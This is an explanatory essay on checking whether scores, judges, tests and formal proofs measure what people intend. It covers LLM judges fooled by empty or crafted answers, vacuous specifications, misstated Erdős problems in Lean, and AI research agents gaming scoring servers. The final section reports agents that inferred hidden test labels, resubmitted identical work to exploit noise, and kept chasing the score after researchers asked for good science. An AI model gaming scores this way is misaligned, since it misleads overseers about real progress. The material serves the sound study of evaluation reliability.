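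Researchers have since looked for measures that pass the random-network test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores on a random version of the language model GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different starting point. The paper suggests using reproducibility as an additional check.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which reads features from a model's activations without an autoencoder, also reports scores for models with random weights as a control. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 after training and 0.608 with random weights. Guessing would score 0.5, so more than a third of the trained model's lead over guessing required no learning. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen, but 11 did in a random version of Mistral 7B.

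Another possible control is to mix up the labels. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested each feature on passages written for a different feature's name. Accuracy fell to 2–4% for sparse autoencoder features. Individual neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so their accuracy stayed at 36–66%. The same score can be informative for one kind of candidate but nearly worthless for another.

### Judges and empty answers

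A developer can test an LLM judge in the same way, by submitting an answer with no real content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did this to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. The paper's "null models" returned the same text for every instruction.

Ordinary constant answers, including some that praised themselves, won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge would have passed a test that used only these. The researchers then wrote a constant text that confused the judge about which answers it was comparing, and it won 76.8%. An automated search for a better version raised its win rate to 86.5%, while the best verified real model won 57.5%. The researchers had tuned the text on a different set of instructions, so keeping the benchmark's instructions secret would not have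 prevented the attack.

The same control can therefore expose either kind of failure. An unoptimised bad input tests whether a score separates typical bad work from good work, while searching for the bad input with the highest score tests whether the score can be gamed. AlpacaEval's judge could distinguish ordinary constant answers from real ones, but an optimiser could still find a useless constant answer that the judge rated above real ones.

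Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found judges that could be fooled without such a search. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to short stock phrases with no reasoning or result, yet the judge kept marking them right, even though it could see the correct answer. The researchers then tried ten answers without content on a range of judges. The table gives the share accepted on a set of general questions.

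| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These models are old, and the rates probably don't apply to current judges. But even a low rate can matter in training. If a model solves only 2% of a set of hard problems, an empty answer that the judge accepts 4% of the time gets twice as much reward on average as trying to solve the problems.

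Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 examples used to train an earlier judge and added 20,000 opening sentences from answers, all marked wrong. Two judges trained on the enlarged set accepted the ten test answers at most 0.2% of the time on the general questions, and the smaller one agreed closely with human graders. On another set of questions, the larger one still accepted one of the empty answers 5.1% of the time. The ten answers were not in the training data, so this is a fair test of similar phrases but not of other tricks. Zhao and colleagues leave open how judges respond to phrases that usually come at the end of an argument.

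When a judge checks answers against a source document, a useful control is to give it the wrong document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave its judge a source from another question. The judge flagged more text as wrong, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance. A developer who counted only the errors found would have credited the judge for those matches.

### Agents that do nothing

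The equivalent control for an AI agent is an agent that takes no action. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks, mainly by checking whether a company's database ends up in the right state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks the right response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. An agent that scores 45% on the airline tasks is therefore only seven points ahead of one that does nothing.

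The same benchmark does well on another control. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) corrupted a single database entry in a recorded run that had passed, and the score fell from 1 to 0. But the paper also found that an agent that did nothing passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Newer benchmarks have begun to publish an inactive agent's score. *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that such an agent passed none of its 397 tasks.

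### Planting faults in a program

*Mutation testing* is a systematic version of the negative control that programmers have used for decades. They plant small faults in a working program and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, the program's tests catch. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) cites 1978 work by DeMillo and colleagues and recommends the method especially when one AI agent writes both the code and its tests.

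Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers orders of £50 or more for free. Its program checks whether `total >= 50` and charges 0 or 5 accordingly. Two tests require a charge of 0 for an £80 order and 5 for a £20 order.

| Planted fault | Charge on £80 | Charge on £20 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | – |
| `>=` becomes `<=` | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Large orders also pay 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
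| Small orders also pay 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 5 | No |
| 50 becomes 60 | 0 | 5 | No |

Together, the tests run every line of the program but catch three of the five faults, a mutation score of 60%. Both surviving mutants charge £5 on an order of exactly £50. Adding a test for that amount would catch them and raise the score to 100%.

Some mutants can't be caught because they don't change what the program does. If all prices are in whole pounds, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` makes no difference to any order, so it shouldn't count against the tests. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, has language models write the mutants and runs a larger set of tests on the survivors to find which are real bugs.

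In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to a benchmark of 100 large programming tasks. They created 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions, for instance by removing a required feature or changing a required value. The original tests caught 61.08% of them, so 657 wrong solutions would have passed. After the researchers added more tests, the tests caught 95.97%.

The first figure is the better guide to how the tests would handle new errors. Peng and colleagues wrote many of the added tests to catch particular surviving mutants and kept each of those tests only if it caught its target, so the second figure measures performance on faults the tests had been fitted to. New wrong solutions would make a fairer test. Planted faults may also differ from the mistakes programmers make naturally, a concern that *EduPluginBench* (2026) says benchmarks of real bugs help to address.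 Researchers can similarly test a formal specification by checking whether a trivial program satisfies it.

### Twenty-eight faulty verifiers

The tests that mark AI agents' work can contain many errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents restore scientific software that no longer runs or build industrial programs from written specifications, and hidden verifiers mark the results. While building and auditing it, the researchers found 28 defects in the verifiers, of which 24 made them reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the AI model in all but one case.

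Negative controls would not have found the 24, because a verifier that rejects everything passes every negative control. Finding them requires a *positive control*, an input that should pass. Liu and colleagues solved each case with the method the specification told agents to use, then checked whether the answer met the required accuracy. They found four accuracy thresholds that the prescribed method could not meet.

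They also looked for cases where several models agreed with one another but not with the reference answer. In one case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, and the reference turned out to include a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is only a reason to investigate, because the models may share a mistake.

One of the two verifiers that accepted incorrect work was for a task to build a fluid flow simulator. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates how the fluid moves from cell to cell. The researchers had a 134-line program with no grid, which used exact solutions printed in the specification and simply reported zero error in a key quantity, the divergence. They renamed one of its output fields without changing its calculations, and it received full marks.

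The verifier had used the error that the program reported instead of calculating it from the program's output. Liu and colleagues had avoided this in another task by having the verifier measure the wiring in a circuit layout directly. They withdrew their earlier claim that the fluid task's exact checks were evidence that the models had written real simulators. The three strongest models had written real ones, but no one could tell this from the score.

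As a negative control, the researchers had already run every task in the benchmark with no agent, and every run had failed. This showed that the starting files did not pass by themselves, but it could not reveal that a program might pass without simulating anything.

The other lenient verifier gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. With 13 circuit designs, passing 12 was enough, so a submission could get full marks even when the verifier had proved one of its circuits wrong.

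The ratio of 24 to two may understate how often verifiers accept bad work. When a verifier rejects a correct program, the failure gives someone a reason to investigate, which may be missing when it accepts a bad program and the result looks like success.

### Failures nobody thought to test

Passing a negative control is weak evidence against other kinds of failure. If a developer draws 300 bad answers at random and the score rejects them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of answers drawn in the same way. But the test would miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers 97% of the time, and an optimiser that tries far more answers may still find it. Zheng and colleagues' winning text, for example, was not a typical bad answer.

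In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed set of tests can miss. They examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks, three of which were designed to avoid weak tests. For each solution, an AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted against the solution only if the solution failed it, the benchmark's reference solution passed it, and another agent agreed that the description required the behaviour it tested.

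By this standard, 1,545 of the solutions, or 34.4%, violated their task's requirements. The overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. One task required a program to produce a smaller compressed file, but its tests checked only the file's length. A model's solution cut off part of a valid file, which made it shorter but unusable.

The method includes a familiar negative control, which is to run the benchmark's tests on the unfixed code. A test that already passes there can't be used to tell whether a fix works. But a test that fails on the unfixed code can still accept an incomplete or dishonest fix. Yao and colleagues could find such cases only by examining what the models had submitted and writing new controls in response, which someone would have to repeat as models change.

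Such searches also depend on someone knowing what counts as bad. Yao and colleagues relied on the task descriptions, which AI agents interpreted, and on the reference solutions. If a description is wrong, as the customer's drawing of the bookcase was, tests based on it won't reveal the error.

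## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones someone tries in a test, and computers can check proofs more reliably than people can. A common tool for this is Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write theorems and their proofs. Its *kernel*, a small core program, checks each step of a proof against the stated theorem. The result doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. A language model may fail ten thousand times before it finds one, but if every step of that proof follows from the rules of logic, the theorem holds.

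Lean can also express properties of programs. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service where a user submits a formal statement without a proof and a language model tries to write one. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition and 850 of 866 statements about programs. Checking took 9% of the running time, and the model's writing took 86%.

An AI system could still try to cheat by leaving a step unproved or changing a definition the theorem depends on. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 formal mathematical statements, therefore accepts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and uses separate tools to detect changes to the surrounding code. The kernel could contain a bug, but this is otherwise the strongest automatic verification available. Even a memorised proof proves the theorem,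 whereas a model can pass a test with a memorised answer or win over an LLM judge with the right vocabulary.

The kernel establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. A formal statement that sets out what a program or proof must satisfy is called a *specification*, and someone still has to determine whether it matches what people meant.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose a shop wants a program that sorts a list of payments from smallest to largest. An engineer writes the specification "for every input, the output is in ascending order", and an AI system returns a program that always outputs an empty list, with a valid proof that it meets the specification. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the proof takes a line or two.

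The engineer then adds the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. The table shows what several programs return for the payments 3, 1 and 3.

| Program | Output | Ascending? | Same amounts? | Same amounts, equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | (empty) | Yes | No | No |
| Returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts but drops repeats | 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
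| Sorts correctly | 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"The same items" can be read in two ways. If it means only that the same amounts appear, a program that deletes one of the two payments of 3 still passes. If each amount must also appear as many times in the output as in the input, then for any list of numbers, only the correct output satisfies both conditions.

Suppose the specification for sorting a shop's payments requires only that the output contain the same payments in ascending order. A program can meet it and still be too slow to use, for example by trying every ordering until it finds an ascending one. Twenty different payments have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so at a billion per second the program could take 77 years. It may not even have to finish, because the most common definition of correctness covers only runs that end. Under that definition, a program that runs forever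 satisfies every specification, so a separate proof is needed that the program stops. If each payment comes with a customer's name, the specification also leaves open which of two equal payments comes first. And if the shop wanted the largest payments at the top, the program sorts them in the wrong order even though its proof is valid.

### Specifications that hold for the wrong reason

The empty list passed because a claim about every member of a group is true when the group has no members. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*. "Every request is answered" is vacuously true of a system in which no request can occur.

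Engineers ran into this problem in *model checking*, in which software explores all the reachable states of a system, such as a chip design, and determines whether a formula holds throughout. If the formula fails, the model checker produces a counterexample for the engineers to study, but if it holds, they usually get only a yes. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), which cites Ilan Beer and colleagues, a yes doesn't guarantee that the system meets the intended requirement, and this is a major problem in practice. Beer and colleagues developed an automatic test for vacuous results in the 1990s.

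Kupferman and Vardi extended the test to a much wider range of formulas in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999). Their example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". They replace "a grant" with something impossible and run the model checker again. A single request would now make the formula false, so if the formula still holds, no request ever occurs. They use the same method to check whether every part of a formula affects the result. The method can also produce an "interesting witness", which here is a run of the system that contains a request and satisfies the formula.

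Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a commercial verification tool, describes a simple version. The tool adds the claim "false" to the end of each rule. If it can prove that claim, the rule's assumptions contradict one another and no input ever reaches the real claim. In one example, a rule begins by looking up the token balance of address zero, but the program always aborts on that lookup, so no valid starting state remains.

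*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but it found no equivalent for the commands and test suites used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. *LASA* (2025) applies vacuity checks to hardware properties that a language model has written.

Because these checks use no information about what people want, software can run them, but they find only one kind of uninformative specification. A vacuity check would catch the sorting program that returns an empty list, because its output never contains two items to compare. It would miss a program that always returns the list 1, 2. Certora warns that its check is a poor measure of how much a specification covers, and refers users to mutation testing.

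### Specifications written by language models

If the same language model writes a program and its specification, it can make the proof easier by requiring less of the program. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often accepted specifications are inadequate. Five language models attempted 762 small tasks in the programming language Rust, using four generation methods. Each of the 13,716 resulting files contained a program, a specification and a proof, and the verifier Verus checked the proof. A specification in Verus has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which states what the program guarantees about its output.

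The researchers scored each specification in six ways. They measured how closely its wording resembled a reference specification, asked an LLM judge whether it matched the intent, and recorded how far the file got through Verus. They also tested the specification on outputs known to be right or wrong, compared it logically with the reference, and checked whether it was trivial.

The triviality check uses Verus to look for a proof that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true. A specification with either flaw would accept any program. The check flagged only 104 of the 7,081 accepted files in the analysis, about 1.5%, while logical comparison with the references flagged 3,765. Most of the specifications flagged by the comparison therefore rejected some programs, but not necessarily all the incorrect ones. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The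 model's specification required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9].

Acceptance by Verus had a correlation of about 0.26 with a specification's correctness. Verus could prove 46.8% of the accepted specifications equivalent to their references, compared with 14.5% of those in files whose proofs had failed. Acceptance is therefore informative, but counting every accepted file as a success would overstate the results considerably.

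It is harder to tell by how much. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed the triviality check, the tests and the logical comparison, and at least one of these checks flagged 53.5%. But more than half of the flagged files were flagged only because Verus failed to prove a logical relation, which may hold anyway. The other flagged files, about 24% of all accepted ones, had a failed test with a counterexample or a provably trivial specification.

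Acceptance was also a poor way to choose between methods. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus 73.4%. But about one in eight of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with about one in 250 of StarVerus's. The models in the experiment are old, so current ones may write better specifications, but training or selecting a system by acceptance still rewards weak ones.

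Some of the references were wrong too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 references that had looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36, including six that were vacuous. One of the 36 was for finding the smallest number in an array, but it did not require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications, which came from five models, included this requirement. When the researchers added it to the reference, 10 of the 11 became equivalent to the reference.

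### Judging a translation by its meaning

Mathematicians mostly write in ordinary language, so someone has to translate their claims before Lean can check them. *Autoformalisation* means doing this translation automatically. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, count a translation as correct only if a proof checker accepts it and it keeps the meaning of the source. To assess meaning, they use LLM judges, which check whether the symbols refer to the right things, whether each formal statement matches its sentence and whether anything is missing. If a check fails, a language model revises the translation, up to five times.

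An extra judge does not always help. Let c be the share of problems for which the existing checks pass a correct translation, and w the share for which they pass a wrong one. Suppose a new judge rejects a fraction f of those correct translations and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. If the sequence of candidate translations stays the same, Xu and colleagues prove that

m × w ≤ new share of wrong translations passed ≤ w + c × f.

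With c = 60%, w = 20%, f = 10% and m = 30%, the new share of wrong translations is between 6% and 26%. It can rise above 20% because a correct translation that the judge rejects goes back for revision, and a wrong version may pass later. If the judge never rejects a correct translation, the share cannot rise.

Xu and colleagues also prove that revision can spoil a correct translation only after some check has wrongly rejected it. The harmful change then survives if no judge checks for that kind of change, if the relevant judges miss it, or if the system keeps it because the proof checker's result has improved. On two sets of mathematics problems, they traced five revisions that lost the meaning of the source. The system kept three of them because they brought the translation closer to passing the proof checker, even though the judges had flagged new errors in two of those three.

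The proof checker accepted many translations that a separate LLM judge found unfaithful. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences, the checker accepted 99.7% of the final translations, but only 63.3% were both accepted and judged faithful. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, the figures were 91.4% and 75.6%. The 75.6% figure is probably too high, because the judge missed 72.1% of the translations that human annotators had marked unfaithful.

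Imperfect judges were still useful. When Xu and colleagues removed the judge that compares each statement with its source sentence, the share of problems with a wrong translation that passed the remaining checks rose from 10.7% to 28.0% on e-SNLI and from 9.0% to 15.2% on ProofNet. One error this judge missed was an added premise that a certain individual was human. The premise was plausible and made the inference easier to prove, but it was not in the source.

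### Erdős problem 124

A faithful translation still isn't enough if the source contains a mistake. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, had proved problem 124 in Lean by itself.

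The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, each at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) for each number d add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, including a separate 1 for each number, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from such a list, each used at most once. For example, 20 = 9 + 7 + 4.

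The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Let x be any power on the list. The powers of d that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summed over every d, these totals come to at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So if the earlier powers can make every whole number up to their total, including x leaves no gap. This argument is known as Brown's criterion.

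In the harder version, the list leaves out the 1s and possibly more of the small powers. The earlier powers may then add up to less than x − 1, so the argument fails. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Anh Nguyễn posted news of the solution at 08:53. About 40 minutes later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". He also pointed out that the proof was very short, which would be unlikely for most interesting problems. Just after noon, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem and that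 Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version came from the original 1996 paper. The easier one appeared in two obscure collections from 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem there.

Another participant, James Hanson, replied that an interesting problem may still have a short proof, since nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's last theorem. But Hanson thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written this problem down wrong. The short proof was a good reason to recheck the statement, but explaining what had happened required Bloom's knowledge of the 1996 paper. Comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have been enough, because Aristotle had proved what that text asked. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions separately and credits the easier one to Boris Alexeev, the mathematician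 who ran Aristotle on the problem.

A similar question arose in January 2026 over problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Aristotle's first proof settled one version of a vaguely worded problem, and it wasn't clear whether Erdős had meant that version. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists the eventual result as answering a strengthened version that people took to be the intended question.

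In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and mathematicians graded 200 of them. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the intended problem. The other 50 correctly answered the wrong question, usually because nobody had told the agent the definitions used on Bloom's website. That is easy to fix, but Problem 75 was harder because the website had accurately copied it from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification would not have helped with any of these errors.

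### Finding faulty statements

By the time *Formal Conjectures* appeared, contributors had fixed 291 unfaithful statements in the collection. Some errors came from the translation into Lean, others from details the original statement left implicit or from mistakes in the original itself. *h1* (2026), which audited part of the collection, gives the example of Erdős problem 507, about the smallest triangle with corners at three distinct points. The formal version allowed negative areas and triangles that used the same point twice, so proving it would not have settled the intended question.

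*h1* also describes a way to game a proof checker. Some problems ask for a value, such as the smallest number with a certain property, and a proof that the value is right. If the solver may enter any expression as the value, it can enter "the smallest number with that property", which makes the proof trivial. *h1* does not count such outputs as solutions.

An audit of 100 statements from Google DeepMind's collection found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove, so even a perfect system would fail them. Three were weaker than intended and could give a system unearned credit. A full proof often exposes such faults, so they may be more common in statements of open problems, which the audited set did not include.

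AI systems can help find such faults. The collection's maintainers regularly use Google DeepMind's AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove its statements, and when they inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. If AlphaProof disproves an easy special case known to be true, one of the definitions must be wrong. The collection includes 2,144 small test statements, many of them for this purpose. But a person still has to decide whether an unexpected proof is a discovery or a sign of a bad translation.

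*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. It took 50 of its formal statements from this collection. AI wrote the other 18, and one of the benchmark's authors then reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that errors may remain, because the team are not experts in Lean.

It also helps if other people write the statement before anyone has a proof, since the prover then cannot adjust it. When OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, it used the Lean statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only superficial changes. The official Navier–Stokes prize problem offers four statements, and OpenAI proved the two that allow such a force. A reader can tell from the statement alone that the proof does not cover a fluid with no outside force.

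### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about the limits of such proofs long before language models could write them. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying how the system should behave, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

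Smith argued that every program and every specification depends on a model, a description of the world that leaves most things out. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree. Smith preferred to call this agreement "relative consistency", because "correctness" suggests that the program does what people want. The proof doesn't show that the model fits the world in which the program will act.

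James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish how an abstract computer would run a program, but that a real computer is a physical object that may be faulty or may not match its description. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs, and that people can find out only from experience.

Fetzer's article drew angry replies. Ten computer scientists complained to the journal that it misrepresented their field, whose researchers already knew that proofs do not guarantee the behaviour of physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) replied that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer's calculations about a bridge, for example, concern a model of the bridge but are still worth doing. Avra Cohn, who had worked on verifying the British microprocessor Viper, accepted much of Fetzer's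 underlying point and warned in 1989 that a proof can cover only a description of a chip.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about how much a proof is worth than about logic. Fetzer's objection has mattered little for machine-checked mathematics. At most, a hardware fault could make the kernel accept a bad proof, and running the check on another computer would probably reveal the error. Smith's objection fits the recent cases closely. Aristotle's proof of problem 124 was valid, as were the 50 proofs that answered the wrong question.

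Despite both objections, machine-checked proofs leave people with much less to inspect. Someone who wants to trust a sorting program can read the two conditions in its specification, however long the program is, instead of having to understand the code or rely on tests. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to know what a long AI-written proof in Lean established can read the theorem, which may be only a few lines, and the definitions it uses.

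Those definitions can be long. Google DeepMind's collection needed 251 files of definitions and supporting results that Lean's main mathematical library did not yet contain, and a mistake in any of them could change the meaning of a short theorem. The saving also depends on the specification being much simpler than the program. Sorting has such a specification, but nobody has written a comparable one for a fair summary of a long document.

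## Reports from AI agents doing research for a score

Most AI research can't be specified as briefly as sorting, so teams that hand it to AI agents usually give the agents a score to raise. In 2026, three teams doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, described what their agents did. Two of the teams worked with Anthropic, and the third was at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation.

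The set-up is similar each time. Several agents work in parallel, each in an isolated environment. An agent proposes a method, writes the code, trains a model and submits the result to a scoring server. The server returns a score, which goes on a leaderboard. All the agents can normally read the leaderboard, along with notes and code, so they can copy or extend the leading method. The agents repeat this for hours or days without a person choosing the next experiment.

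An AI agent of this kind can draw samples and keep the best, but it can also form a theory of how the server computes the score and test it with its next submission.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker model that makes mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small, with half a billion parameters in the weaker one and four billion in the stronger. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

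The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy when trained on true labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on true labels. A method that gets the student to 64.6% using only the teacher's labels has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that gets it to 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

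Those accuracies are invented, but the two scores are real. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The difference is probably too large to be luck, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and learn something about the test set from each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. The 0.97 is therefore not a held-out result, and the best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high.

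#### Exploits nobody predicted

The agents also raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen:

- On mathematics and coding tasks, they found patterns in the data that predicted the right labels without the teacher's help.
- They trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- They worked out some of the hidden test labels from changes in the returned score.
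- On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and did the same things.

Running a program is an excellent way to find out whether it works, and it gave the agents more accurate labels than the teacher's. It counts as an exploit only because the researchers wanted a method for problems where nobody can check an answer by running it. The score depends on how many predictions are right, not on how the agent arrived at them, so this exploit was bound to register as progress.

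A common defence is an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. The coding task had one, with harder problems than those in training. But on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these tests too, probably because the same patterns were in both sets. For example, if one language model's programs are more often correct than another's on easy problems, the same may well be true on hard problems.

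Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which they considered hardest to exploit. They then tried two of the resulting methods on mathematics and coding, allowing only the settings to change. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's abilities before training, which were much weaker in coding. These results are better evidence of real progress than the 0.97, because the agents had not used scores on those tasks to develop either method.

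In a further trial, the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the original search, where another method reached 0.97. It corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own preferences between answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The other methods might still transfer, but nobody had yet shown a benefit at that scale.

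### Three tasks at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 Arcadia Impact described three tasks it had given to teams of four to six Claude agents. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced about 200 submissions. To find out what an agent was trying to achieve, the researchers copied its conversation partway through a run and asked the copy about its work. A judge model then scored the agent from 0, if it was pursuing only the measurement, to 100, if it was pursuing the result the researchers wanted.

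#### A steady climb

In the simplest task, agents had to teach a model made-up bundles of features, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing features when given the others. The score was accuracy on hidden data, provided that the model stayed coherent. The score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well.

The conversations with the copies gave a more mixed picture. One agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor's. Another had decided the practice score was uninformative and was working directly on the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row.

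Arcadia Impact considered these small acts of gaming that had not spoiled the run as a whole. No one could have detected them from the rising curve, because a leaderboard shows the best score so far, and a lucky resubmission can raise that score just as a better method can.

#### A score at its ceiling

Another task was to plant a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in a model so that it survived further training. The server retrained each submitted model in a fixed way and tested whether the backdoor remained. The score reached its maximum immediately.

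The agents noticed that the score was saturated and built harsher tests of their own. They used these tests to improve their methods and eventually found a way to plant backdoors that random further training does not remove. Arcadia Impact rated this run as by far its most successful. When it repeated the task with one fewer agent, the new team reached the same conclusion about the score and also built stronger tests.

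Arcadia Impact's explanation is that agents with no score left to raise were free to pursue what the researchers wanted. That may be right, but without a run on the same task with a harder score, it is hard to tell whether the maxed-out score or the task itself made the difference. Backdoors also make the next step unusually obvious, because retraining the model more aggressively creates a harder test. On a task without an obvious next step, agents might have done much less with a useless score.

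The researchers also found the agents' descriptions of their work harder to understand as the run went on, a problem Arcadia Impact has seen in all its runs. So even a run that seemed to be going well needed a lot of checking.

#### A noisy judge

The most open-ended task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had taken on Claude's opinions. No fixed test could score such a post, so an LLM judge did. After about 150 submissions, the post had changed little beyond its wording and sentence order. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and all of them ended up repeatedly submitting the same text in the hope of a new high score.

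When the researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the agents stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score. The researchers later repeated the task with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions, and the new agents behaved the same way. In one exception, an agent restarted with an empty memory and began to collect data from an online forum instead of resubmitting, but it then lost first place on the leaderboard and went straight back to chasing the score.

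The judge's scores gave no information about the small differences between versions of the post, and their noise made the judge gameable. Arcadia Impact also suspects that the task made matters worse by telling the agents which conclusion to argue for, which may have led them to infer that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

#### How much the runs show

The evidence for saturation is the strongest, because anyone can see from the record that the scores started at the ceiling. The evidence of gaming in the other two tasks comes partly from the agents' own accounts, which deserve less trust. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent about its goals may also change its answer, because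 the question suggests that someone is worried about them.

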